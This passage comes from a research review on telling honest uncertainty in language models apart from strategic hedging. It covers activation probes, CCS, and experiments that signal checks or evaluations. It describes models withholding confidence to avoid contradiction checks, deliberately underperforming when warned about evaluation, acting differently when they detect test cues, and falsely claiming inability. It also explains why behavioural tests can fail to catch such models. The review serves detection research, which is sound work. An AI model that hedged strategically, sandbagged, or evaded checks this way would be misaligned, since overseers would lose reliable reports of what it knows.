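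Hedges pose a practical problem because "it could go either way" contains no answer to mark right or wrong. Researchers can instead read the activations at the end of the question, before the model replies, or add a candidate answer to the text and read the activations after it.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an open model with extra training in forecasting. The model read news articles about a question, reasoned in writing, and gave a short answer with a probability that the answer was right. The researchers trained probes on questions with known outcomes, trying all 36 layers and three ways of combining activations from different tokens. They chose a probe that uses information about which activations rise and fall together over the text. It ranked answers about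 as well as the alternatives, and its probabilities were much better calibrated than those from probes that used a weighted average of the activations.

On 3,020 answers, expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right, was 0.044 for this probe and 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. But the two ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's advantage therefore came from better-scaled probabilities. When the model stated about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Anyone with the same record of outcomes could correct much of this overconfidence by relabelling 93% as 70% and 75% as 44%, without looking inside the network.

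The result was stronger for two general-purpose models from the GLM family, which had no special training in forecasting. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated probability, and a calibration error of 0.102, compared with 0.255. The probe kept its ranking advantage when Sarfati and colleagues removed cases in which the written reasoning had already given a probability. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the ranking advantage that remained after a similar control could have been due to chance. So in at least one model, the activations contained information about correctness that was missing from the stated probability.

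Stated confidence predicted accuracy poorly in all three models, but the forecaster's errors were the opposite of what strategic hedging would produce. It was overconfident above 50% and close to calibrated below. If it had often reported low numbers when its confidence was high, its low-confidence answers should have been right more often than those numbers indicated.

Small models often state a confidence that hardly varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Google's Gemma 3 4B reported near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities. Probes scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on which part of the network and text they read. A gap between probe results and stated confidence is easy to find in such a model because its answer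 is nearly always the same, such as "95%".

This pattern of overconfidence has exceptions. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares how decisively reasoning models word their answers with several estimates of their underlying confidence. On two of those estimates, when the wording and the estimated confidence didn't match, the wording was usually less decisive. Strategic hedging could produce this mismatch, but so could a habit of cautious phrasing.

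### Why the number and the probe come apart

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that the gap is a failure to read out information that the network already has. They studied three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained two probes. The accuracy probe, trained on activations from a prompt that asked only for a solution, predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly across 50 attempts. The stated-confidence probe predicted the number the model would give when asked only to rate its confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model they report in detail, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in its target on new questions, and the stated-confidence probe explained up to 85%.

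The weights of the two probes, **w**₁ and **w**₂, were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical directions). Probes with perpendicular weights can still give strongly related readings, because the covariance between the readings is **w**₁ᵀΣ**w**₂, which also depends on how the activations vary together (Σ). Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees they found for random sets.

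Using a different measure of the two directions, Miao and Ungar found a similarity of +0.26 when the prompt asked the model only to rate its confidence, and −0.63 when it also asked the model to solve the problem. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But the joint prompt asked for the rating first, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the added instruction alone seems to have been enough to cause the reversal. A probe trained with one prompt format could therefore give misleading readings with another.

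The stated-confidence direction affects what a model says. Miao and Ungar shifted activations along it for each question until the stated confidence matched the accuracy probe, which cut Llama's calibration error on maths problems from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points. Training can also improve calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training Llama-3-8B to state calibrated confidence reduced the average excess of confidence over accuracy from 0.523 to 0.045. The paper attributes this to a sharper mapping from activations to stated confidence late in the network, and finds that the training did not simply lower confidence everywhere.

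If training can repair this late mapping, it could presumably also teach a model to turn high confidence into "hard to say" at the last stage. A probe in an earlier layer might still detect the high confidence. This is a good reason to take the internal view seriously, but none of these studies tested a model that had been given an incentive to hedge. They show that stated confidence differs from probe readings even without such an incentive, so a gap alone does not establish that a model is hedging strategically.

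### Information that a model encodes but doesn't use

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether models register errors that they do not mention. They wrote 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step, so the model had to continue from it. Across five model configurations, a probe distinguished contexts with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The AUROC stayed above 0.91 for types of error that were not in the probe's training data.

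The four configurations without extended reasoning never hedged in 258 attempts each. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the answers collapsed to two extreme values with indistinguishable error rates. The model seems to detect a problem without reporting it, but the same probe predicted whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

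The title's "knowing" is too strong for this result. For one model, a probe on the average of the token embeddings, the activations before the first layer, already reached about 0.91. Much of the signal may therefore come from which numbers appear in the text. Replacing the planted step with a newly generated one also made the probe trigger far less often, but the answers did not improve to the same degree. Goel and colleagues accordingly claim only that the information is decodable. To show that a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity and see whether behaviour changes, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues did when they steered activations in their abstention study.

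A network can also contain facts that the model can't state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which a given score ranks the right answer higher. The knowledge is external if the score comes from token probabilities, including the probability that the model calls the answer true, and internal if it comes from the activations. A model has hidden knowledge when an internal score beats every external one by a clear margin.

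Researchers tested three open models on about 1,700 questions about who people married, which companies made products, which labels musicians recorded for and who wrote particular books. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and used a language model to mark them against the known answer. A linear probe ranked answers better than any external score, with an average relative improvement of 40%. The improvement was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

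The model had no reason to hide the name of someone's spouse, and it seems to have been unable to produce it. Similarly, people often can't recall a name that they would recognise on a list, and their "I don't know" is honest. In these cases Gekhman and colleagues supplied the right answer themselves and tested whether the activations favoured it, which measures recognition rather than recall. The fact that a probe can identify the right answer behind a hedge therefore doesn't show that the model withheld it.

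### Searching for truth without labels

All the probes so far needed known answers for their training, and those are missing for the questions on which hedging is hardest to judge. Burns and colleagues tried to do without them. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". It records the activations for both and subtracts the average of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. It then looks for a probe whose probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ for the two statements minimise

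[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²,

averaged over all the questions.

The first term is the negation check, applied to activations instead of answers, so a probe that always answers 0.5 satisfies it. Burns and colleagues noticed this and added the second term, which is zero only if the probe gives one of the two statements a probability of zero. The loss per question is now 0.25 for the probe that always answers 0.5, 0.09 for one that answers 0.7 and 0.3, 0.01 for one that answers 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for one that answers 1 and 0.

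This removes the trivial solution but also penalises honest uncertainty. Suppose the network represents a 70% chance that the company will default, and a probe reads it correctly. Tripling the probe's weights and its constant would raise its output from 0.7 to about 0.93 and cut the loss from 0.09 to about 0.005, even though the network still represents a 70% chance. A CCS probe can therefore at best indicate which answer the network treats as more likely. It doesn't reliably measure how much more likely, which is the information needed to tell a strategic hedge from an honest one.

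If the activations carry no information, so that the two statements look identical to the probe, the loss is lowest when the probe gives each statement a probability of 0.4. The loss is then 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, lower than the 0.25 for answering 0.5, even though the two probabilities add up to only 0.8. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) corrected this downward bias in their own version of the loss in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*.

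CCS was moderately good at finding correct answers. Across five models and ten datasets, it was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their tendency to favour one option. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. They acknowledge that the unusual prompt, rather than imitation of the wrong answers, may have caused the fall.

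The loss also doesn't specify which side of the probe means "true". Swapping *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ leaves it unchanged, so the probe might classify every true statement as false. The published accuracies use whichever labelling scored higher on the test questions, though Burns and colleagues describe a way to identify the "true" side without labels, using claims joined by "and".

CCS also requires the model to evaluate the statement it reads. A model that hedges out of habit, because it has learned to answer a whole topic with "hard to say", may never work out an answer. A probe would then find nothing, as it would with a model that was honestly unsure.

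### The objection that the probe finds whatever is prominent

Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be consistent under negation, although Burns and colleagues had hoped that few features other than truth would be. Let *h* be such a feature, with value 1 or 0 for each question, and let the probe answer *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. The first term of the loss is then (*h* − *h*)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. For the hedging problem, *h* could be the answer the user seems to want or the answer a checker would accept.

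The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and searched for a probe that separated positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word perfectly, as did two simpler methods based on the main pattern in the activations.

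The next experiment was more realistic. The prompt described Alice as an expert everyone agrees with and gave her randomly chosen opinion of each film review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In another version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the prompt didn't state her answer to the question being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answers, though the simpler methods mostly got these questions right. Farquhar and colleagues concede that in the film reviews a probe may have detected something more superficial, such as whether the word "positive" appeared twice.

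CCS also made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most and does not use consistency. This suggests that the consistency requirement contributed little to CCS's performance. In Burns and colleagues' own comparison, principal component analysis was right 70.1% of the time, about one percentage point below CCS.

One reply is that only a few features in a network will behave like truth, so a researcher could list them and work out which one represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. A model can predict internet text better if it represents the beliefs of political groups, famous people and different cultures, and each set of beliefs would be roughly consistent. Testing for more kinds of consistency would not help much, because a simulated person's beliefs could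 pass those tests too.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix for the more superficial distractions. It notes that the original method of subtracting averages removes only the most prominent difference, the one between "Yes" and "No". The next most prominent feature may not be knowledge, so the paper changes how the activations are normalised before the search begins. This could plausibly remove an effect like the one from "Banana" and "Shed", but it would not show whether the remaining feature is the model's belief or the belief of someone it is simulating.

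The random-word experiment is still a useful test for any label-free probe of hedging. A tester could add an irrelevant word, or an opinion attributed to a checker, to half of the prompts and see whether the probe tracks that addition instead of hedging. If it does, that is a strong reason to discard the probe, but a pass rules out only the distractions the tester tried.

### Correctness and confidence as targets

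A probe for correctness estimates how often answers with similar activations were right. This may differ from the model's own confidence *c*. Suppose a model is wrong about most questions on minor football leagues and doesn't register that it is unreliable there. A correctness probe can learn that activations typical of football questions go with wrong answers and read 30%, while the model acts as though it were 90% sure. The probe then predicts whether the answer is right better than the model's confidence does, but it is wrong about what that confidence is.

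Labels do not solve this, because they record facts about the world rather than what the model knows. Farquhar and colleagues note that researchers have no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what the researchers themselves know. Other training targets have different faults, as the table shows.

| Training target | Needs correct answers | Likely reading if the model hedges strategically |
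|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | Yes | How often similar answers were right, whatever the model believes |
| The confidence the model states | No | The professed doubt, if the training statements were hedged too |
| Agreement among repeated answers | No | Little of use if the repeated answers are also hedges |

Agreement among answers comes closest to confidence in the sense of *c*, but some studies that appear to measure agreement use labels of which answers are correct. Cacioli calls his training target self-consistency, but it counts how many of ten answers are correct. On 36.5% of his questions, none were, and the target was 5% confidence. A model that gave the same wrong answer all ten times would get that target too, though it would be perfectly consistent and presumably confident.

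A tester could train a probe on statements or repeated answers from situations where the model has no reason to hedge, then apply it in situations where the model has one. This would avoid the need for labels, but the probe's readings would have to mean the same thing in both kinds of situation.

### From easy questions to hard ones

For questions whose answers nobody can check, the usual plan is to train a probe on easier questions with known answers and then apply it to the hard ones. This works only if the network represents confidence along the same direction in both cases and a given probe reading corresponds to the same probability.

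Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on 3,999 problems from a standard maths benchmark and applied them to 580 solutions to harder competition problems. For the ordinary version of Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC on the harder problems was 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. For a version with additional training in stating calibrated confidence, the probe again ranked answers better (0.929 against 0.865), but recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error (0.125 against 0.143). On forecasting questions from an unfamiliar news source, the forecaster probe's calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.140, though it still beat the stated probabilities. A probe's ranking of answers seems to transfer better than its numerical confidence, so a reading of "90%" on an unfamiliar kind of question deserves less trust than the ranking.

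Other internal signals can fail in very hard conditions. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on identifying food in photographs. For one model, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly under most conditions. In severely darkened photographs, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its average token probability fell by only about 6 percentage points and no longer clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The study used about 100 photographs per condition and did not test probes, but a probe trained on well-lit photographs could fail in the same way.

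Competition maths also has answers that people can check. On easy questions, the truth, the model's belief and the opinion of a well-informed person nearly always match, so a probe could learn any of the three and score equally well in training. The three differ on questions that people cannot answer, where nobody can check which one the probe has learned.

The incentive to hedge can also differ between training and use. A tester might train a probe on easy questions where a confident answer carried no risk, then use it where a contradiction would be penalised. If the prospect of a penalty affects only the late step from confidence to words, the probe could expose the hedge. If it also changes the activations that the probe reads, the probe's estimate would fall along with the stated confidence, and a strategic hedge would look honest. A separate problem is that a probe trained on one honest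 model and one deliberately deceptive model could learn to tell the two apart without learning anything about honesty.

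## The view that a strategic hedge follows the check rather than the question

A tester who can't read the model's activations, or who doubts what a probe has learned, can look at when the model hedges. Honest uncertainty depends on the question, so it should rise as questions get harder and stay the same when only the chance of a check changes. A strategic hedge is a response to the check. Suppose a model reads a company's accounts and says the company will probably default, but says it could go either way when a notice warns that someone will compare this answer with its others. The accounts are the same both times, so they can't explain the change.

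A single hedge gives little evidence of whether it is honest or strategic. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined 44 replies in which models trained under different penalties for wrong answers declined to answer. Models trained with low penalties mostly suggested that they could solve the problem with more time, while those trained with a high penalty more often cited real difficulty. But the replies read much the same whether the model had avoided a mistake or declined a problem that models with lower penalties often got right.

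### An experiment that varies the check

The tester needs a few hundred questions of varying difficulty but doesn't need to know the correct answers, because difficulty can be estimated from human ratings or from features of the question, such as how far ahead the model has to forecast. The tester first asks the model for its best answer to each question and its confidence in that answer, in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention a check or offer the option to decline. The tester then asks the same question in further conversations, half of which include a notice that someone will compare the answer with the model's answers to related questions. A judge who doesn't know which replies followed the notice marks each reply as a hedge or a commitment.

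A regression then separates the possible causes:

logit Pr(hedge) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*D* + *β*₂*E* + *β*₃*DE* + *β*₄*c*.

Here *D* is 1 for a hard question and 0 for an easy one, *E* (exposure) is 1 if the notice appeared, and *c* is the confidence from the first conversation. An honest model hedges less as *c* rises, so *β*₄ is negative, while *β*₂ and *β*₃ are zero. The difficulty coefficient *β*₁ may also be small, because difficulty affects hedging mostly by lowering confidence. A habitual hedger has a high *β*₀ and other coefficients near zero. A strategic hedger hedges more when the notice appears, at the same confidence and difficulty.

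Researchers have to measure a model's confidence before they tell it about the check. A notice that makes a model hedge may also make it state lower confidence, and controlling for that lowered number would hide the effect. Kumaran and colleagues took this precaution in their abstention study by measuring confidence from token probabilities before the models had the option to abstain. They also collected stated confidence in a separate run, and it still predicted abstention after they controlled for difficulty.

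The numbers in this table are invented. They give the share of a model's replies that hedge.

| | No check signalled | Check signalled |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 10% | 40% |
| Hard questions | 60% | 70% |

Without the notice, the model hedges 50 percentage points more on hard questions than on easy ones, as an honest model might. The notice adds 30 points on easy questions and 10 on hard ones, whereas for an honest model the right-hand column would match the left. With *c* left out, the regression gives *β*₁ = 2.60, *β*₂ = 1.79 and *β*₃ = −1.35. The interaction is negative because the notice adds less hedging on hard questions, where the model was already hedging more. With 100 independent replies in each cell, chance could easily produce the 10-point increase on hard questions but not the 30-point increase on easy ones.

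More refusals don't necessarily mean that a model is misreporting its uncertainty. A stricter check raises the confidence that any model sensitive to the penalty needs before it answers. With the payoffs used earlier, this threshold could rise from 50% to 75%. An honest model would then decline more often, but the additional refusals would all be on questions where its confidence was between 50% and 75%. It would decline at 95% confidence only if it treated a caught error as more than 19 times as bad as a correct answer is good.

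The tester should therefore ask for a probability as well as an answer in both conditions. A check can justify raising the threshold *T*, but it isn't evidence about whether the company will default. If a model states a 90% chance of default without the notice and 60% with it, it has changed its report of *c*, which the payoffs don't justify.

### Evidence from audits and public bets

No published experiment seems to have signalled to a model that its consistency would be checked and measured whether it hedged more. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes more broadly that earlier work had not sufficiently examined how abstention changes with context when the model's knowledge stays the same. Existing studies vary something other than the check or measure something other than hedging.

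The closest match is *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which varied the check. Models reported how much different factors mattered, and an auditor checked some of the reports. When the amount of checking depended on what a model reported, five language models, pooled over four datasets, reported zero for more of the factors that really mattered. A simulated rational agent did the same under that rule, and adding a minimum level of checking that didn't depend on the report made its reports truthful again. The paper treats the language-model results only as evidence of the direction of the effect.

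Hedging could help a model in the same way. "It could go either way" gives a consistency checker little to contradict, just as a factor reported as zero gives an auditor little to examine. However, the study was about explanations rather than confidence, and its models received feedback over several rounds, so they could learn what the auditor did. A model that sees a notice only once has to infer on its own that hedging helps.

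Prasad and Nguyen (2025) compared models' private and public confidence in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*. Ten models debated copies of themselves on six motions, so each side had an even chance. After each of three speeches, each debater wrote private reasoning and bet between 0 and 100 on winning. In one condition the bets stayed private, and in another both debaters saw them. A separate model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each bet matched the private reasoning.

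| | Private bets | Public bets |
|---|---|---|
| Average opening bet | 64.1 | 63.5 |
| Average closing bet | 75.2 | 74.2 |
| Bet below the private reasoning | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Bet below, where the reasoning gave a number | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| Bet above the private reasoning | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Bet above, where the reasoning gave a number | 14.8% | 15.7% |

The opening bets did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.708). In both, models rarely bet less than their private reasoning indicated, which is the pattern strategic hedging would produce. Such bets were somewhat more common in public, but among bets with a number in the reasoning, the rise from 2.7% to 4.8% was only from about five bets to about seven. The analysis also excluded bets of 10 or less, which may have removed some of the clearest cases. Models bet more than their reasoning indicated far more often. In one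 transcript, a model called the debate very close and then decided to bet more than 50 to show how confident it was.

Prasad and Nguyen suggest that the public bets show strategic adjustment, but the average bets give little support for this. Debating also rewards looking strong, so betting publicly gives a debater a reason to bluff rather than hedge. Under the rules given to the judge, the winner collected the opponent's bet and the loser forfeited its own, so the best bet was always zero. If the winner also gained the amount of its own bet, the best bet was the maximum for any debater with a better than 50% chance of winning. Neither reading of the rules rewards a debater for betting its real probability of winning, so the study is weak evidence of how models would behave if a confident answer exposed them to a check.

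### When "can't" seems to mean "won't"

Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't* (2025) collects cases in which a model's claims of inability depended on the subject rather than on what the model could do. When asked whether, morality aside, it was able to draw various things in ASCII art (pictures made from text characters), Claude 3 Sonnet said it could draw a cat, a mango and two friends, but not a bomb, death or a person bullying another person. In about three quarters of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant subjects, it said it could draw only the pleasant one, and it never said it could draw only the unpleasant one.

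Like the exposure design, these comparisons have the advantage of holding the relevant ability roughly constant. A model that can draw a puppy can presumably draw a half-starved zombie puppy, so its denial that it can is false. A tester can establish this by comparing the two replies, without knowing any correct answers.

The cases with Claude 3.5 Haiku are less clear. When asked to search GitHub, a site for sharing code, for "robins singing", the model listed repositories, but it said it couldn't search for "robins fighting". It had no internet access, so its statement that it couldn't search was true, and the seemingly helpful list of repositories was misleading. A difference between two replies in a hedging test therefore doesn't show which one is honest.

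None of these cases varied the chance of a check. A learned aversion to unpleasant subjects would produce the same pattern as a calculated excuse. Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often the models behave this way or why.

### Neutral and pressured answers

*The MASK Benchmark* applies the two-condition comparison on a large scale, with 1,500 examples and 30 models. To establish what a model believes, it repeats the neutral question three times, adds two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and requires the answers to agree. This sets a standard for what counts as a settled belief, which makes it a useful precedent for measuring *c* beforehand.

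The honesty score is less suited to measuring hedging, because it is 1 − P(Lie) and replies such as "some people say" count as evasions, not lies. A model therefore raises its score if it hedges instead of lying, and keeps the same score if it hedges instead of telling the truth.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, the lowest rate of the ten models listed, so it scored 73.4%. But no model in the results was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27% of Claude's cases must have been evasions, refusals or cases without a consistent belief.

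The benchmark is informative about hedging when a model has a consistent belief under neutral questions but evades under pressure, because this shows that the model had an answer and withheld it. However, the benchmark applies pressure by giving the model a reason to say something false, not by threatening to check its answer. The evasion may therefore be a compromise between an instruction to mislead and a tendency to avoid lying, which is closer to caution than to strategic hedging.

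Models may deceive less when their claims can be checked. *DecepEval* (2026) gave models inducements to deceive in ten categories of work. Deception rates exceeded 70% in medicine, law, finance and AI research, but reached only 37.2% in software engineering. The paper suggests that executable tests may expose false claims there. Software differs from medicine in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence. If checks do deter false claims, a model might answer honestly or hedge instead, and a measure of deception that ignores hedges would not distinguish the two.

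### Prompts that signal an evaluation

A tester can also signal a check without announcing one, by asking the same question once as a formal exam question and once as a casual chat message. A model that behaves differently whenever it recognises a test should answer the two versions differently, while an honest model should answer them the same way, provided that it does equally well on both styles when it has no incentive to hold back. The casual version has to keep every detail that the answer depends on, or the formal one will be easier.

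Telling models explicitly about an evaluation has mixed effects. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, had three models read documentation about an evaluation before they answered its questions. A simple warning, written by a person, that high scores would trigger the removal of capabilities changed accuracy very little. After another model repeatedly rewrote the warning to make it more persuasive, accuracy on simple arithmetic fell from nearly perfect to below 10% for two of the three models.

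Chaudhary describes this as heightened awareness of evaluation, but the comparison doesn't isolate awareness. The models also read about an evaluation in the control documentation, including a warning that low scores would trigger the removal. The incentive differed, as did the emotional force of the text. The experiment is better evidence that a strong enough prompt can make models hold back answers they have. The models also gave wrong answers rather than noncommittal ones. The simple warning did almost nothing, which is more useful for designing a hedging test. If a short notice about consistency checks fails to change a model's hedging, the notice may just have been too weak.

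### A check may honestly prompt more care

People who expect a review often reread their work, and some discover that they are less sure than they thought. A model could do the same, in which case extra hedging after notice of a review would be honest. The pattern across questions helps to distinguish this from strategic hedging. Careful rereading should confirm most answers to easy questions, so hedging on those should stay low or fall. In the invented table, hedging increased most on easy questions, which careful rereading alone doesn't explain well.

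A notice that asks the model to think carefully but doesn't mention a check is a more direct control. If it raises hedging as much as the notice about a check does, more careful thinking is enough to explain the effect. The tester can also hold the reasoning fixed by having the model reason before it sees any notice, then asking for its confidence with and without the notice about a check.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) ran a similar test with other kinds of context. It gave a model the same partial solutions under different context conditions and asked how confident it was in them. On average, the model reported lower confidence under the baseline condition than under the others. Context can therefore change stated confidence even when the reasoning stays the same, so the control condition needs a neutral notice of about the same length rather than a blank space.

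### A warning may change how the model reads the question

A notice adds words, and models are very sensitive to wording. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gave models a scoring rule that made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence, and phrased it in several ways. Models abstained 24% of the time when the rule was stated as point penalties, and 35% and 10% of the time with two paraphrases. They abstained 9% of the time with a line asking for brevity, and 55% with a line that gave permission to abstain but no threshold. Changing the threshold affected abstention less than changing the wording did. An exposure effect of 30 points from a single notice would be well within that range.

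Results on conversational pressure are similarly ambiguous. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered abstention by 31.9 points in Google's Gemma when the evidence was neutral. An insistent user raised it by 41.3 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss. That increase could be a retreat under pressure, but the insistent user also asked the model to confirm a claim, so the model may have abstained honestly because the evidence didn't confirm it. The paper states that its design can't separate the two explanations.

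The tester can control for this by writing five or ten versions of both the check notice and the neutral notice, and counting an exposure effect only if it is clearly larger than the differences among versions. The reply options must also stay the same in both conditions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to one test made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite choose it 38.6% of the time, while accuracy fell from 76.5% to 54.1%. A notice that mentions "I don't know" as an acceptable reply could have the same effect.

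Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, used a control that keeps the vocabulary of monitoring but reverses its meaning. They ran 100 debates among copies of GPT-5.2 on whether AI is conscious, under five notices. One said that university researchers were observing, recording and evaluating the agents. Another used the same words to deny this. A third replaced the researchers with an automated auditing system. The agents' vocabulary grew more varied over a debate, by about 25% under human monitoring, 22% under the automated system, and 18% when the researchers were only an audience. The study didn't measure hedging, though models hedge a great deal on its topic. Its negated notice would work well in a hedging test, since a model that reacts only to words such as "evaluate" should react to both versions.

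Even with a negated notice, a model may have learned in training to sound cautious whenever a prompt announces an evaluation, which would be a habit rather than a strategy. Changing what a hedge achieves can separate the two. One notice could say that the checker will compare only definite answers, and another that it will follow up every reply, including hedges, until the model gives a number. A model that hedges strategically should hedge less under the second notice, because hedging gains it nothing there, while one that hedges out of habit should hedge about equally under both. The second notice borrows an idea from *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, in which checking that didn't depend on what the simulated agent reported restored its truthful answers.

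The notices must also contain nothing that bears on the facts. *The MASK Benchmark* avoided prompts claiming that new evidence pointed to some conclusion, because these could change what a model believes or make it less certain. A notice that "many models get this question wrong" would break this rule, since it would give a model a good reason to hedge more.

### A model that always expects a check

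The hardest case is a model that hedges as if someone may check every answer. It would hedge equally with and without the notice, so the regression would show no exposure effect. Finding no effect therefore doesn't rule out strategic hedging, although a large effect can be evidence of it.

It isn't clear how common such models are. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which the rate of complying with requests differed by more than 1% between contexts for only five of 25 models. That could mean that most models don't act on signs of being watched, or that they always act as though they are being watched. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on the effects of models' stated awareness of being tested. It also cites work in which training models on documents about evaluation design made them score as safer, though they never mentioned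 being tested. A tester who looks only for remarks such as "this seems to be an evaluation" could miss such a change.

The tester can check whether the notices work by asking the model, in a separate conversation with the same notice, how likely it is that someone will compare the answers. If the model gives the same figure under every notice, a hedging rate that also stays the same is uninformative. The tester can also vary the stated chance of a check from none to certain, which may reveal a gradual response that two conditions would miss. Both controls can fail if the model conceals its suspicions as well as its confidence. If the model always expects a check, no notice will change its hedging, and the tester can only compare checkpoints from before and after the training that could have taught it to expect one.

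## The view that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

On the sceptical view, every behavioural test faces the problem raised by a model that always expects to be checked. On any set of questions, a strategic hedger could in principle behave exactly as an honestly unsure model would, and no analysis of that behaviour could then tell the two apart.

### Two models with identical behaviour

Suppose a tester has the accounts of 500 companies. An honest model estimates a 50% chance of default for each company, while a hedging model estimates 95% but always acts as if its estimate were 50%. It states 50% when asked for a probability, and it declines both the four-to-one bet on default and the equivalent bet on survival. If the tester then adds evidence that is three times as likely for a company heading for default as for one that is not, the honest model moves to 75%. The hedging model's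 own estimate rises to about 98%, but it also reports 75%.

Any set of replies, bets and updates is then equally likely to come from either model. So for any rule that flags some behaviour as strategic,

Pr(flag | honest model) = Pr(flag | hedging model).

A test that flags 90% of such hedging models also flags 90% of the honest ones. Asking more questions of the same kind or using a better statistic doesn't help. Smolin and Wilder found that the best models' answers fit together well, but such a hedging model's answers would too. It would also pass Yamin and colleagues' tests whenever the honest model did, in line with their caveat about sophisticated deception.

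Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general version of this view for tests of whether a model has the goals its developers intended. The theorem assumes that the tester observes behaviour in a finite set of situations, that a model may react to cues that it is being tested, and that two possible models behave alike in the tested situations but differently elsewhere. The last assumption is close to the conclusion itself. To show that it can hold in practice, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when the prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour changed when the prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly. Ordinary training can therefore produce a model that behaves well only when it sees a certain cue, but this model imitated a well-behaved one imperfectly, since a less explicit prompt exposed it.

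Something must also make it true that the hedging model believes 95%. On the view that choices reveal belief, a model that acted on 50% in every possible situation would believe 50%. The hedging model must therefore differ from the honest one somewhere outside the test. The difference could be in its activations, or in how it would behave on another task, such as trading the companies' bonds when it thinks nobody will compare its trades with its answers. The sceptical argument limits what a tester can learn from the 500 cases, but other evidence may distinguish the models.

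### The same hedging rate from different thresholds

Counts of hedges are ambiguous even when neither model is imitating the other. Let *o*(*p*) = *p*/(1 − *p*) be the odds that correspond to a probability. In a simple version of the two-stage rule, a model with confidence *c* and threshold *T* hedges with probability

Pr(hedge) = *o*(*T*) / [*o*(*T*) + *o*(*c*)].

A model with a confidence of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.6 has odds of 1 and 1.5, so it hedges 60% of the time. A model with a confidence of 0.95 and a threshold of about 0.966 has odds of 19 and 28.5, so it hedges 60% of the time too. Multiplying both odds by the same number never changes the rate. If both odds are 19 times as high for the more confident model on every question, the two models' hedging rates match on every question, easy or hard.

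Changing the stakes may not distinguish honest uncertainty from strategic hedging either. If the tester catches every error, a payoff-maximising model answers without hedging only when its odds of being right exceed *L*/*G*, where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer and *G* is the reward for a right one. The confident model would behave like the unsure one at all stakes if it treated each penalty as 19 times as bad as the tester intended.

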